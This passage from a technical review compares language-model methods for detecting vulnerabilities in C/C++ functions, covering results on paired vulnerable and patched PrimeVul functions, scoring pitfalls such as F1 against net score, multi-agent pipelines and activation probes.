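| Model and prompt | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
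| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67 | 13.83 | 77.84 | 2.66 | 3.01 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 4.61 |

Chain of thought more than doubled GPT-4's pair-correct rate, but the reversed rate rose almost as much, so the net score improved by only 1.2 points. Ding and colleagues called the results no better than random guessing, which is slightly too harsh. GPT-4 got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, and a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the patch had no effect on its answers. The effect is still very small. Newer models also do poorly with a single prompt. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2,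 and found that they got 7% to 18% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the reasoning of eight leading models as well as their verdicts. Its automated test, SecLLMHolmes, compares the models along eight dimensions using 228 code scenarios. The models gave different answers when asked the same question again, often gave explanations that were wrong or did not match their verdicts, and did poorly on real-world code.

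Those models are now old, but the OpenVul experiments of 2026 still found faulty reasoning behind most of an untuned model's correct "vulnerable" verdicts.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same model

Ouchebara and Dupont compared prompting with fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

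| Method | Vulnerable functions flagged, PrimeVul | Safe functions flagged, PrimeVul | Accuracy, PrimeVul | Accuracy, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 91% | 89% | 51.0% | 39.9% |
| Six random examples | 44% | 16% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Six examples, vulnerable ones from the same CWE category | 44% | 14% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Six retrieved examples | 64% | 30% | 67.0% | 70.0% |
| Brief training on the six retrieved examples | 78% | 39% | 69.0% | 78.0% |
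| Fine-tuning to write the label | 53% | 38% | 57.3% | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a classification head | 69% | 21% | 74.0% | 94.9% |
| The same, plus brief training on retrieved examples | 85% | 32% | 76.8% | 97.0% |
| UniXcoder, fully fine-tuned | 78% | 23% | 77.0% | 94.3% |

Without examples in the prompt, Llama flagged nearly every function in PrimeVul as vulnerable. With six random examples, it flagged far fewer, and its accuracy rose by 13 points. Choosing vulnerable examples from the right CWE category gave almost no further improvement.

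Retrieval helped much more on BigVul (11 points over random examples) than on PrimeVul (3 points). One likely reason is that BigVul contains many duplicate functions, so retrieval can put a copy of the test function in the prompt along with its label.

Ouchebara and Dupont conclude that fine-tuning is crucial for this task, but on PrimeVul it clearly beat prompting only in the versions of Llama with a classification head. Llama fine-tuned to write the label did worse than Llama with any of the few-shot prompts. The versions with a head also started from Llama's base model, while the label-writing version started from the instruction-tuned model, so the head may not account for the whole difference. The best Llama model only matched UniXcoder, which has about one sixty-fourth as many parameters.

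#### Why the F1 score is 0.77 here and about 0.2 elsewhere

On PrimeVul, the best Llama model had an F1 of 0.77, averaged over the vulnerable and safe classes, while Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored only about 0.2. The scores differ mainly because the studies balanced the classes differently. Ouchebara and Dupont randomly removed safe functions until the two classes were equal, whereas Ding and colleagues kept all 25,216 safe functions alongside the 695 vulnerable ones. The test split does not explain the gap, since both studies used PrimeVul's original split by date.

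UniXcoder, which appears in both studies, flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the safe ones in the balanced test. At those rates, it would produce about 542 correct warnings and 5,800 false ones on the full test set, giving a precision of 8.5% and an F1 of about 0.15. That is slightly below the 0.21 that Ding and colleagues measured. The best Llama model would have an F1 of about 0.13. The two studies do not contradict each other, though a stricter threshold would raise both F1 scores somewhat.

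The balanced test also provides little evidence of how models handle patched functions, because a random draw of 695 benign functions from PrimeVul's test set would include fewer than 20 patched versions of the vulnerable ones. Huang and colleagues' models reached similar F1 scores when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, but flagged almost every patched function as vulnerable.

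### Retrieving lessons from past fixes

A search for similar code can return functions that resemble `greet` but are unrelated to its flaw. *Vul-RAG* (2024) instead retrieves written descriptions of past vulnerabilities and their fixes.

To prepare these descriptions, a language model reads old vulnerabilities with their patches. For each one, it describes what the code does, what caused the flaw and how the patch fixed it. It replaces specific names with general terms so that the description can apply to other code.

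The model summarises what a new function does, and a search finds lessons from code with a similar purpose. The model then takes each lesson in turn and checks whether the function has the cause of the vulnerability it describes and whether it already contains the fix. It stops at the first lesson that shows the function to be vulnerable. If no lesson does, it labels the function safe.

A good lesson for `greet` would be that the code copied data into a fixed-size array without checking the data's length, and the fix compared that length with the array's size. Asking about the fix points the model to the one line that differs between the two versions.

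The test set, PairVul, has 586 pairs from the Linux kernel, and the lessons come from 2,317 other kernel pairs. *Vul-RAG* did best with GPT-4o, getting 32% of pairs right. The published recall figures imply a net score of about 16%. *Vul-RAG* outperformed plain GPT-4 and GPT-4 with retrieved code on every measure. However, the researchers split the pairs at random, so some lessons may come from fixes made after the test function was written, or even from the same commit. *Vul-RAG* would probably do worse on new code.

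*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models, reusing the original lessons. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 26% of pairs right, the same as in the original study. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 30% to 22%, but it ran out of memory on 21 pairs, so Kaniewski and colleagues do not treat that result as representative.

They then tried newer and more varied open models, and scores levelled off at about 30%. They conclude that more capable models alone do not improve the method much. However, the additional models had at most about 33 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger commercial models. With the default settings, each function needs at least one call to summarise it and up to six more to check three lessons.

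### Debate between four roles

*Let the Trial Begin* (2025) introduces VulTrial, a mock trial in which a language model plays all four roles. The security researcher acts as prosecutor, listing each suspected vulnerability with the reasoning behind it and its possible impact. The code author defends the function, a moderator acts as the judge, and a review board acts as the jury. In later rounds, the researcher also sees what the code author and moderator wrote.

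With GPT-4o, VulTrial correctly labeled both functions in 81 of PrimeVul's 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions (18.6%). It swapped the labels in 50 pairs, for a net score (correct minus swapped) of 7.1%. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with the same model got 40 pairs right and swapped 29, for a net score of 2.5%. VulTrial did better, but it still flagged 53% of the patched functions as vulnerable.

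With GPT-3.5, VulTrial got 68 pairs right, which seems close to the GPT-4o result, but it reversed the labels in another 62. Fine-tuning GPT-4o for the task raised the number of correct pairs to 96 and the net score to 10.3%.

The debate adds no information about the program. If the code author argued that every caller of `greet` checks the length first, the other roles could not look at the callers to check this claim. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding et al., 2026) notes that extra debate rounds reduced VulTrial's performance by more than 15%, and attributes this to the roles conceding points to each other without new evidence.

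### Adding program structure

Two pipelines from 2026 use program analysis to give the model more to work with than the function's text.

#### VulTriage

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VulTriage*, start from the function alone and prepare three descriptions of it:

- **Structure.** A parser extracts the order in which statements can run and the path each value takes. Templates turn this into plain English. For `greet`, the text would say that `len` goes from the function's parameters into `memcpy`.
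- **Known weaknesses.** The model guesses up to two types of vulnerability, and a search retrieves matching entries from MITRE's CWE list, with their example code.
- **Purpose.** The model describes what the function does, including how it handles input and memory, without speculating about anything the code does not show.

The model then answers yes or no to a final prompt that combines these descriptions with the code. With GPT-4o, VulTriage got 147 of 435 pairs right (33.8%) and reversed 29, a net score of 27.1%. It flagged 54% of the patched functions, so its advantage over VulTrial came from finding more of the vulnerable ones (81% compared with 60%). VulTriage took 34.5 seconds per function.

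Tang and colleagues removed each description in turn and tested the result on 131 pairs. The full pipeline got 55 of these right, compared with 42 to 45 for the reduced versions, so all three descriptions seem to help. But 55 of 131 is 42%, well above the pipeline's 33.8% on the full test. Either the smaller sample was easier, or the pipeline's answers vary between runs.

VulTriage's main result may not hold up, because Lbath and Amini (2026) report in *REVA* that they could not replicate it. They also ran VulTriage's published code on three newer open models, and it got 14% to 26% of pairs right. For now, 26% is better supported than 33.8%, but another independent attempt would be valuable, since Lbath and Amini were comparing VulTriage with their own detector and do not explain why their replication failed.

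#### AEGIS

AEGIS takes both the function and the project it belongs to, and uses the model DeepSeek-V3.1 in four steps.

1. The model lists suspicious lines in the function, assuming that all outside data could come from an attacker. The two lines it is most confident about go to the next step.
2. Static analysis traces the variables on those lines backwards and forwards through the code. When the trail leads into another file, the model decides whether to follow it.
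3. The model argues that the code is exploitable, then argues that it is safe, and gives a preliminary verdict. Both arguments have to cite lines from the trace.
4. In a separate call, the model audits the arguments and can overturn the verdict if it finds a specific flaw in the reasoning.

AEGIS got 122 of 435 pairs right (28.0%) and reversed 63, for a net score of 13.6%. It flagged 37% of the patched functions as vulnerable and cost about $0.09 per function.

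Fang and colleagues tried following between one and ten suspicious lines per function. Following two lines gave the most correct pairs, 122, while three gave 112 and ten gave only 93 at almost four times the cost. The 122 is probably somewhat inflated because they compared these settings on the test set itself.

Removing the two-sided argument had the largest effect, reducing the number of correct pairs to 57, while removing the audit reduced it to 94. The audit overturned 186 verdicts, nearly all from "vulnerable" to "safe", and was right in 56% of these cases. This is only slightly better than chance, since overturning the same number of "vulnerable" verdicts at random would have been right about 47% of the time.

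Many of its mistakes involved missing checks. A trace records the code that exists, so an argument based on missing code can look like speculation. This is a serious weakness for a flaw like the one in `greet`, where the only evidence is that no line compares `len` with the array's size.

#### Results side by side

All the results in this table are for PrimeVul's 435 pairs.

| Pipeline and model | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | Patched functions flagged |
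|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GPT-4o | 9.2% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 17% |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 18.6% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 53% |
| AEGIS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 37% |
| VulTriage, GPT-4o (not replicated) | 33.8% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 54% |
| VulTriage, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 14.0% | 6.9% | 7.1% | 76% |
| VulTriage, Qwen3.8-27B | 16.1% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 75% |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 7.6% | 18.4% | 46% |

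VulTriage's performance depended heavily on the model. With two of the three open models, its net score was about the same as VulTrial's with GPT-4o.

These pipelines are also slow and can be expensive to run on a whole project. For 100,000 functions, AEGIS would cost about $9,000. By Lbath and Amini's figures, VulTriage would cost roughly $900 to $6,100 with the open models, and VulAgent, in which several agents propose and check hypotheses, would cost between $6,300 and $31,000.

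Lbath and Amini's own detector, REVA, costs about $100 for the same number of functions. It gives a language model the function and some information about the project, and a small trained classifier then uses the model's internal state to predict whether the function is vulnerable. With GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA got 22.3% of pairs right and reversed 2.3%, for a net score of 20%. When Lbath and Amini gave the same models the same prompt and asked for a yes or no, test accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower. The models therefore seem to pick up information about vulnerabilities that their yes-or-no answers don't reflect. However, the comparison favours REVA because its classifier had learned from PrimeVul's training pairs.

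### The 64% result

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, report by far the highest score of any prompting pipeline on PrimeVul. Their system, Phoenix, got 275 of 427 pairs right, or 64.4%, with models of only 9 and 14 billion parameters. (They left out eight of the 435 pairs because of formatting errors.)

Phoenix also has three steps:

1. One model receives the vulnerable function, its patched version, the CVE description and the commit message. It cuts the code down to the part that matters for the flaw.
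2. A second model receives the shortened versions, again with the CVE description and commit message. It writes a "behavioural contract", a rule that the patched version follows and the vulnerable one breaks.
3. A third model sees one version at a time and decides whether it follows the contract.

For `greet`, the contract might require the function to return an error without copying anything if the length is 24 or more. The third model would then only have to look for that check, rather than work out that the length was a problem.

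The score therefore depends on information from the patch and the CVE record, neither of which exists for a vulnerability that nobody has found. Wang and Huang argue that this is not data leakage, because the third model is never given the patch or the two versions together. But the contract gives it the most important information in the patch. *SBVUL* likewise objects that the ground truth enters the specification.

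Without the contract, Phoenix got 85 pairs right (19.9%). Even this result relied on the patch, which the first model had used to select the relevant code. VulTrial, VulTriage and AEGIS were not given the patch, so their results are not comparable with Phoenix's 64.4%. No independent team appears to have reproduced the 64.4%.

Wang and Huang suggest that, in practice, contracts could come from existing tests, security policies or human experts, but they have not tested this. A more immediate use would be to check whether another copy of a program still contains a known flaw, since the CVE record and patch would be available.

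The errors are informative because the task was much easier. Phoenix missed 60 vulnerable functions, and for 44 of them the third model confidently classified the code as following the contract. In one example from PHP, a loop continued while an unsigned number was at least zero, which is always true. The model treated this condition as a valid boundary check.

Some of the warnings counted as false alarms may have been correct. Wang and Huang judged that 17 of the 97 warnings about patched functions pointed to real security concerns. In the emulator QEMU, the patched code contained a developer's note about the problem Phoenix reported.

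They also found ten cases in PrimeVul where similar functions from the same project had opposite labels. In one case, identical code from the programming language mruby is labeled as the fixed version of a function for one CVE and the vulnerable version for another. A detector that gives the same code the same verdict must get one of those two pairs wrong. Because there are only ten such cases, and the functions in most of them are not identical, they can explain very little of the low scores elsewhere.

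### The newest models

*SBVUL* (November 2026) reports the most recent pair results, for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It gives each model tools for searching the project and asks it for the exact statements an attacker could exploit. One agent proposes candidate statements, and a second checks each one and marks it confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. A function counts as vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

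With Opus 5.5, this pipeline got 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right, the best result so far from one that was not given the patch. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the lead over VulTriage's 33.8% is uncertain, though the lead over its 26% with GLM-5.3-Flash is fairly clear.

False alarms are still a problem. Depending on the model, the second agent confirmed a statement in 23% to 61% of the patched functions. The highest precision for individual statements was 31.5%, so more than two-thirds of the confirmed statements counted as wrong. That is far more than the surveyed Microsoft developers would accept.

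Some of those warnings may be about real flaws that the patch did not fix. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which also requires a correct explanation, Opus 5.5 gets 75.5% of pairs right. The rule presumably ignores warnings about other problems in patched code, as the OpenVul judge does. If so, the newer models are much better at recognising that a particular flaw has been fixed than at declaring a function safe.

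Another reason for caution is that Opus 5.5 also drafted the list of exploitable statements used for grading. The researchers checked every vulnerable function by hand and changed the list for only six, but they may have been inclined to accept a plausible draft. The models could also have read about many of the vulnerabilities during training, since about two-thirds date from 2021 or 2022.

One multi-step pipeline, VulnAgent-R2, was also tested on PrimeVul's full test set, where about 3% of functions are vulnerable. *SBVUL* reports an F1 of 0.39 there, compared with 0.70 on DiverseVul. The PrimeVul score is nearly double that of Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but slightly below the 0.42 of Zheng and colleagues' small fine-tuned detector. If VulnAgent-R2 found half of the vulnerabilities, an F1 of 0.39 would mean that about 68% of its warnings were wrong.

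## What the test scores measure

The studies described so far report F1, accuracy or pair-correct rates, and a detector can look good on one of these and useless on another. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested how much a score depends on how researchers calculate it. They collected answers from 68 models and scored the same answers using different measures and ways of reading the verdict. They also reran some models with a tighter limit on answer length.

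Seven of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, were run through commercial interfaces and tested on pairs of functions from six benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks, including PrimeVul, were already public and supplied up to 200 pairs each. The sixth is a new set of 5,705 C and C++ pairs from PrimeVul and other sources, and 1,000 of them were used in the tests. The other 61 models, which are open and have 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, were tested only on those 1,000 pairs. Every model received the same prompt and classified each function three times, and the majority answer counted.

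### A detector that ignores the code

A score means little until we know what a detector with no ability would get. Cichoń and Dmitruk use a null model for this, an imaginary detector that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability p. Given a vulnerable function and its fixed version, it correctly flags the first and clears the second with probability p(1 − p). It is equally likely to reverse the pair by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one. Its expected net score, the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it reverses, is therefore zero for every value of p.

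Its F1 is not zero. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, half of its warnings are right, so its precision is 0.5. It flags a share p of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is p. That gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × p / (0.5 + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p).

| Flag rate p | Pair-correct | Reversed | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 0 | 0.17 |
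| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 64% | 4% | 0 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

The easiest way to raise F1 on a balanced test is to flag more functions. A detector that flags every function scores 0.67 but gets no pairs right. GPT-4o came close to this on the JitVul benchmark. With a plain prompt, it had an F1 of 0.66 and got 1% of the pairs right.

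A model's F1 can change greatly just because it flags more code as vulnerable. Among the Llama 3.1 models that Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned, the one trained on PrimeVul flagged almost nothing, and its published accuracies imply an F1 of about 0.03. The one trained on VDISC flagged nearly everything, and its accuracies imply an F1 of about 0.65.

Some tests reward flagging even more directly. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used only vulnerable functions, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Accuracy on this test is the same as recall, and precision is always 100%.

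### Whether GPT-4 did worse than guessing

The net score removes the effect of the flag rate, because it equals the share of vulnerable versions flagged minus the share of fixed ones. For GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting in 2024, the figures that Ding and colleagues published add up as follows:

- vulnerable versions flagged: 12.94% + 54.26% = 67.20%
- fixed versions flagged: 8.33% + 54.26% = 62.59%
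- difference: 4.61 points, the same as 12.94 − 8.33.

Ding and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 "could not even outperform the random guessing", based on the share of pairs each labeled correctly: 12.94% for GPT-4 and 22.70% for their random guesser. But the guesser also reversed the labels in 24.65% of pairs, compared with 8.33% for GPT-4. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones gives GPT-4 a net score of about 5% and the guesser about −2%, which differs from zero only by chance.

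The guesser gave the two versions different verdicts in about half of the pairs, while GPT-4 did so in only 21%. Its pair-correct rate was low because it usually gave both versions the same verdict. GPT-4's net score was slightly better than the guesser's.

A small change to the null model shows why pair-correct rates can mislead like this. Suppose p varies from pair to pair but is the same for both versions in a pair, because the detector responds to features they share, such as a call to `memcpy`. The net score is still zero, but the pair-correct rate can be anywhere from zero to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average flag rate. For example, a detector that always flags both versions in half of the pairs and neither version in the other half gets no pairs right and reverses none. A pair-correct rate below 25% therefore doesn't prove that a model does worse than chance. A rise towards 25% doesn't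 prove progress either, since a model could achieve it by answering more randomly.

Fang and colleagues compared AEGIS, the four-step pipeline described earlier, with ReVD, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. ReVD had the higher net score (15.6% against 13.6%), which they argue is inflated because ReVD flags so many functions that it rarely reverses a pair. But frequent flagging also makes it rarer to get a pair right. ReVD flagged 74.0% of the vulnerable functions and 58.4% of the fixed ones, while AEGIS flagged 50.3% and 36.8%. The net score is the difference between these two rates, so flagging more functions of both kinds doesn't raise it. AEGIS raises far fewer false alarms, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it isn't better at telling the versions apart. ReVD isn't clearly better either, because the gap between the net scores is only nine pairs out of 435.

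### F1 and pair scores for the 2026 models

Cichoń and Dmitruk had 42 combinations of model and benchmark for the seven commercial-interface models. Ranking these combinations by F1 gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the both-flagged rate, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The correlation between F1 and the pair-correct rate was 0.16, with a margin of error that includes zero.

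The table gives the results on the 1,000 pooled pairs, with the pair-correct rate on PrimeVul in the last column.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 | Pair-correct, PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 0.67 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 0.63 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 0.66 | 17% |
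| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.67 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.52 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.61 | 7% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint-highest F1 on five of the six benchmarks, but it got only 8% to 12% of the pairs right on those five. DeepHat, an open 7-billion-parameter model tuned for security work, is an even clearer case. It flagged both versions as vulnerable in 99.3% of the pooled pairs and got 0.5% of the pairs right, yet its F1 was 0.67, the same as Grok 4.3's.

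The pair-correct rate can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B, by far the smallest of the seven models, got more of the pooled pairs right than Opus 4.8, but it also reversed about six times as many, so Opus has a clearly higher net score.

Scores depend about as much on the benchmark as on the model. The gap between the highest and lowest pair-correct rates among the seven models is 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and a single model's rate varies by 5 to 16 points between benchmarks. Small gaps are mostly noise, because the margin of error on 200 pairs is about five points either way. On PrimeVul, Grok 4.3 is ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, but the gap between those two is too small to rank them. Only three of the 36 comparisons between models ranked next to each other were statistically clear.

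These results come from a single prompt with no tools. Language models can do better than this, as Opus 5.5 did when it reached 42% with tools and a second agent.

### Models that match the null

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% margin of error on the net score included zero. All 37 are open models, of which there were 61, and all seven models in the table did better than the null on the pooled pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is typically two or three points either way, so some of the 37 may have a small ability that the test could not detect. The best open model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B modified not to refuse requests, had a net score of 21.9%, the same as Grok 4.3.

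The simple null model doesn't fit exactly, because at a given flag rate the language models gave both versions the same verdict more often than it predicts. In the median model, the both-flagged and both-cleared rates were each 5.5 points higher than predicted. These two excesses are always equal, so they count as one finding. For 64 of the 68 models, the verdicts on the two versions were clearly related.

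Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. That slightly overstates the result for the 30 models whose net scores were clearly above zero, because the patch changed some of their verdicts. But even Grok 4.3 gave both versions the same answer in 71% of pairs.

Training for security work did not help. The seven security-tuned models had net scores between about −3% and +4%. One of them, OpenVul, had a net score of 16% on its developers' own test. On this test, it flagged 96% of all functions and had a net score of 3%, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B, the model it started from.

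Two differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Unlike OpenVul's developers, Cichoń and Dmitruk supplied no code from outside the function and counted every "vulnerable" verdict on a patched function as an error, even if it concerned a different flaw. Still, a model that flags 96% of functions doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check.

### Reading the verdict

A program has to turn each answer into a yes or a no. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked for a first line reading "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" and searched for it automatically. Other studies give the whole answer to a model judge. To compare the two methods, Cichoń and Dmitruk also had three open models judge every answer on the pooled pairs.

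For most models it made no difference. The median change in the pair-correct rate was 0.1 points. For a few it mattered a great deal:

- One version of gpt-oss-20b, altered so that it doesn't refuse requests, wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of pairs, but its analysis often concluded otherwise. Its pair-correct rate was 0.6% by the verdict line and 16% to 18% according to the judges.
- One judge, gpt-oss-120b, often read an answer of "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", mostly on patched functions. This cut GPT-5.2's rate from 11.1% to 6.4%.
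- Ministral-3-8B put its verdict in bold type, which the search program didn't recognise. Allowing for the formatting raised its rate from 8.3% to 11.4%.

A judge model can also return a verdict on an empty answer. In a smaller check, Grok 4.3 served as the judge and returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty answers it was given.

A judge has a much larger effect when it grades the explanation as well as the verdict. *Beyond True or False* (2026) counted a correct "vulnerable" verdict only if the reasoning was sound. Leading models such as Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% on the verdict alone and 29% to 50% with the reasoning included. Grading explanations also seems to separate strong models from weak ones. In the OpenVul tests, which used such a judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 got three times as many pairs right as the untuned Qwen3-4B. When only the verdict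 is graded, large models often score no better than small ones, because small models get credit for lucky answers.

### Limits on length

A model that reasons at length can reach the token limit before it gives a verdict. PrimeVul's published settings allow 1,024 tokens for chain-of-thought answers. At that limit, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers, and at 4,096 tokens the share fell to 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1 needed a limit of 32,768 tokens to reach a similarly low share, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still hit that limit in 10% of its answers.

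Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens improved its pair-correct rate by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error from −2.2 to +6.7. The comparison, which used 90 pairs and no other models, rules out a very large effect for GPT-5.2 but provides little evidence about models that write longer answers.

### Prompt wording, language and human readers

The experiment varied the scoring but used only one prompt, and other work suggests that wording matters. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that models detected fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned the benefit of letting safe code through quickly. A warning about the consequences of missing a flaw hardly changed their verdicts. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) found that harmless changes in the amount of security jargon altered a model's verdict or the lines it pointed to, even though the code was the same. A different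 prompt could therefore change the flag rates in the table, and therefore F1. We don't know whether it would also change the net scores.

All the pairs are in C or C++, so the results may not hold for languages such as Python or Java, where buffer overflows are rare. Most of the code was also public before the models existed, so some models may have memorized the fixes.

The most important missing measurement is how well people do on these pairs. Some pairs may be impossible to decide from the function alone, and if many are, a net score of 22% could be closer to the best achievable result than it looks.

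### Signals inside the models

A model might also hold more information about a function than its answer shows. As the model reads code, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model.

Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on the pooled pairs and tested them on projects not in the training data. They counted how often the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one; random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On six open models, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The same models' written verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, counting each tie as half correct. Comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no" gave 45% to 55%.

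Differences in code length may explain this result more simply than the models detecting flaws without reporting them. Security patches usually add code, as the patch for `greet` does, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs. Always calling the shorter version vulnerable would therefore score higher than every probe. The researchers tested this explanation by running the probes on two subsets. The table shows the range or median over 67 models, next to results for a classifier that only counts the words and symbols in the code.

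| Method | All 1,000 pairs | 564 pairs of nearly equal length | 125 pairs where the patch removed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 76–83% | 78% | 55% |
| Word counts | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| "The shorter version is vulnerable" | 87.5% | about 50% | 0% |

When the versions were nearly equal in length, the probes still did much better than word counts, so they use more than length. But they scored close to chance where the patch removed code. They most likely detect the kind of code that patches add, such as a bounds check. That helps with `greet`, but it would not help with a flaw that a developer fixed by deleting a dangerous call.

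The probes also had an advantage over the written verdicts, because they were trained on labelled pairs and only had to rank two versions, while the models had to classify each function without such training. The model also may not use a signal that a probe can find. Testing whether it does would require changing the activations and checking whether the verdict changes, which nobody has done here.

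#### From ranking pairs to judging one function

A developer usually has one version of a function and wants to know whether it is safe. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this is than comparing a vulnerable function with its fixed version. They took eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and computed the direction given by the average difference between the activations for vulnerable and fixed C functions. In 87% to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its fix. But when a probe scored functions one at a time, a random vulnerable function outscored a random fixed one only about 65% of the time.

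Both results can be true because a patch changes a function's activations only slightly, while the activations of two unrelated functions differ a lot. Patching `greet` might lower its score a little but still leave it above the score of another, vulnerable function, so no single threshold would separate safe code from unsafe code.

Melo and colleagues suggest using the signal in code review, where the old and new versions are both available. They also warn that the direction may reflect code changes in general. Testing this would require pairs from ordinary clean-up work, and the one set they found, in C++, has only 16 examples. The concern is serious because the probes fail on patches that remove code. A tool that treats added code as a sign of safety could approve a change that adds a vulnerability.

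The evidence from Python is weaker. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on four types of weakness and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes ranked 61% to 67% of the pairs correctly, while the models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs. But the probe was significantly better than the model's "yes" and "no" probabilities after chain-of-thought reasoning for only one of the five models. In preliminary runs on weaknesses typical of C and C++, the probes did no better than chance. This conflicts with the other two studies and may be due to the small amount of training data.

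#### REVA

REVA, the lower-compute alternative to multi-step pipelines described earlier, uses such signals to check one function at a time for vulnerabilities. Before a scan, agents write a description of the project, including which inputs an attacker could control. For each function, REVA adds a static analyser's findings and information about callers and helper functions. The language model processes all this in a single pass and generates no text. A small probe then computes a risk score from the model's activations at four layers, using only the function's own tokens.

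The probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. When Lbath and Amini replaced this weighting with a plain average, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, so the useful evidence is probably concentrated in a few places. Removing all the added context lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, which was within the margin of error.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA took about a second per function and was 60.0% accurate on PrimeVul's test pairs. Accuracy on pairs is always 50% plus half the net score, which was 20%. REVA's accuracy had been 66% in cross-validation on the older functions, and Lbath and Amini attribute the drop to the test code being newer. Testing on projects that were not in the training data had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

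REVA rarely reverses a pair (2.3%), possibly because its training rewards scoring a vulnerable function above its fix. That training could also teach it to look for added code, and the published results don't separate patches that add code from patches that remove it. REVA flagged 40% of the patched functions. If it flagged ordinary safe functions at the same rate, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms in a project of 100,000 functions. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but Lbath and Amini haven't tested one. They plan to use REVA as a first filter that passes the riskiest functions to a slower agent.

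## Whether the function holds the answer and whether models use it

A model that classifies a vulnerable function and its patched version the same way may be relying on features unrelated to the flaw, such as the order of the parameters. It may also lack information, because the code that makes the function safe or unsafe is elsewhere in the program. Better training could fix the first problem, but it can't supply code that is missing from the model's input.

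### Edits that leave the flaw in place

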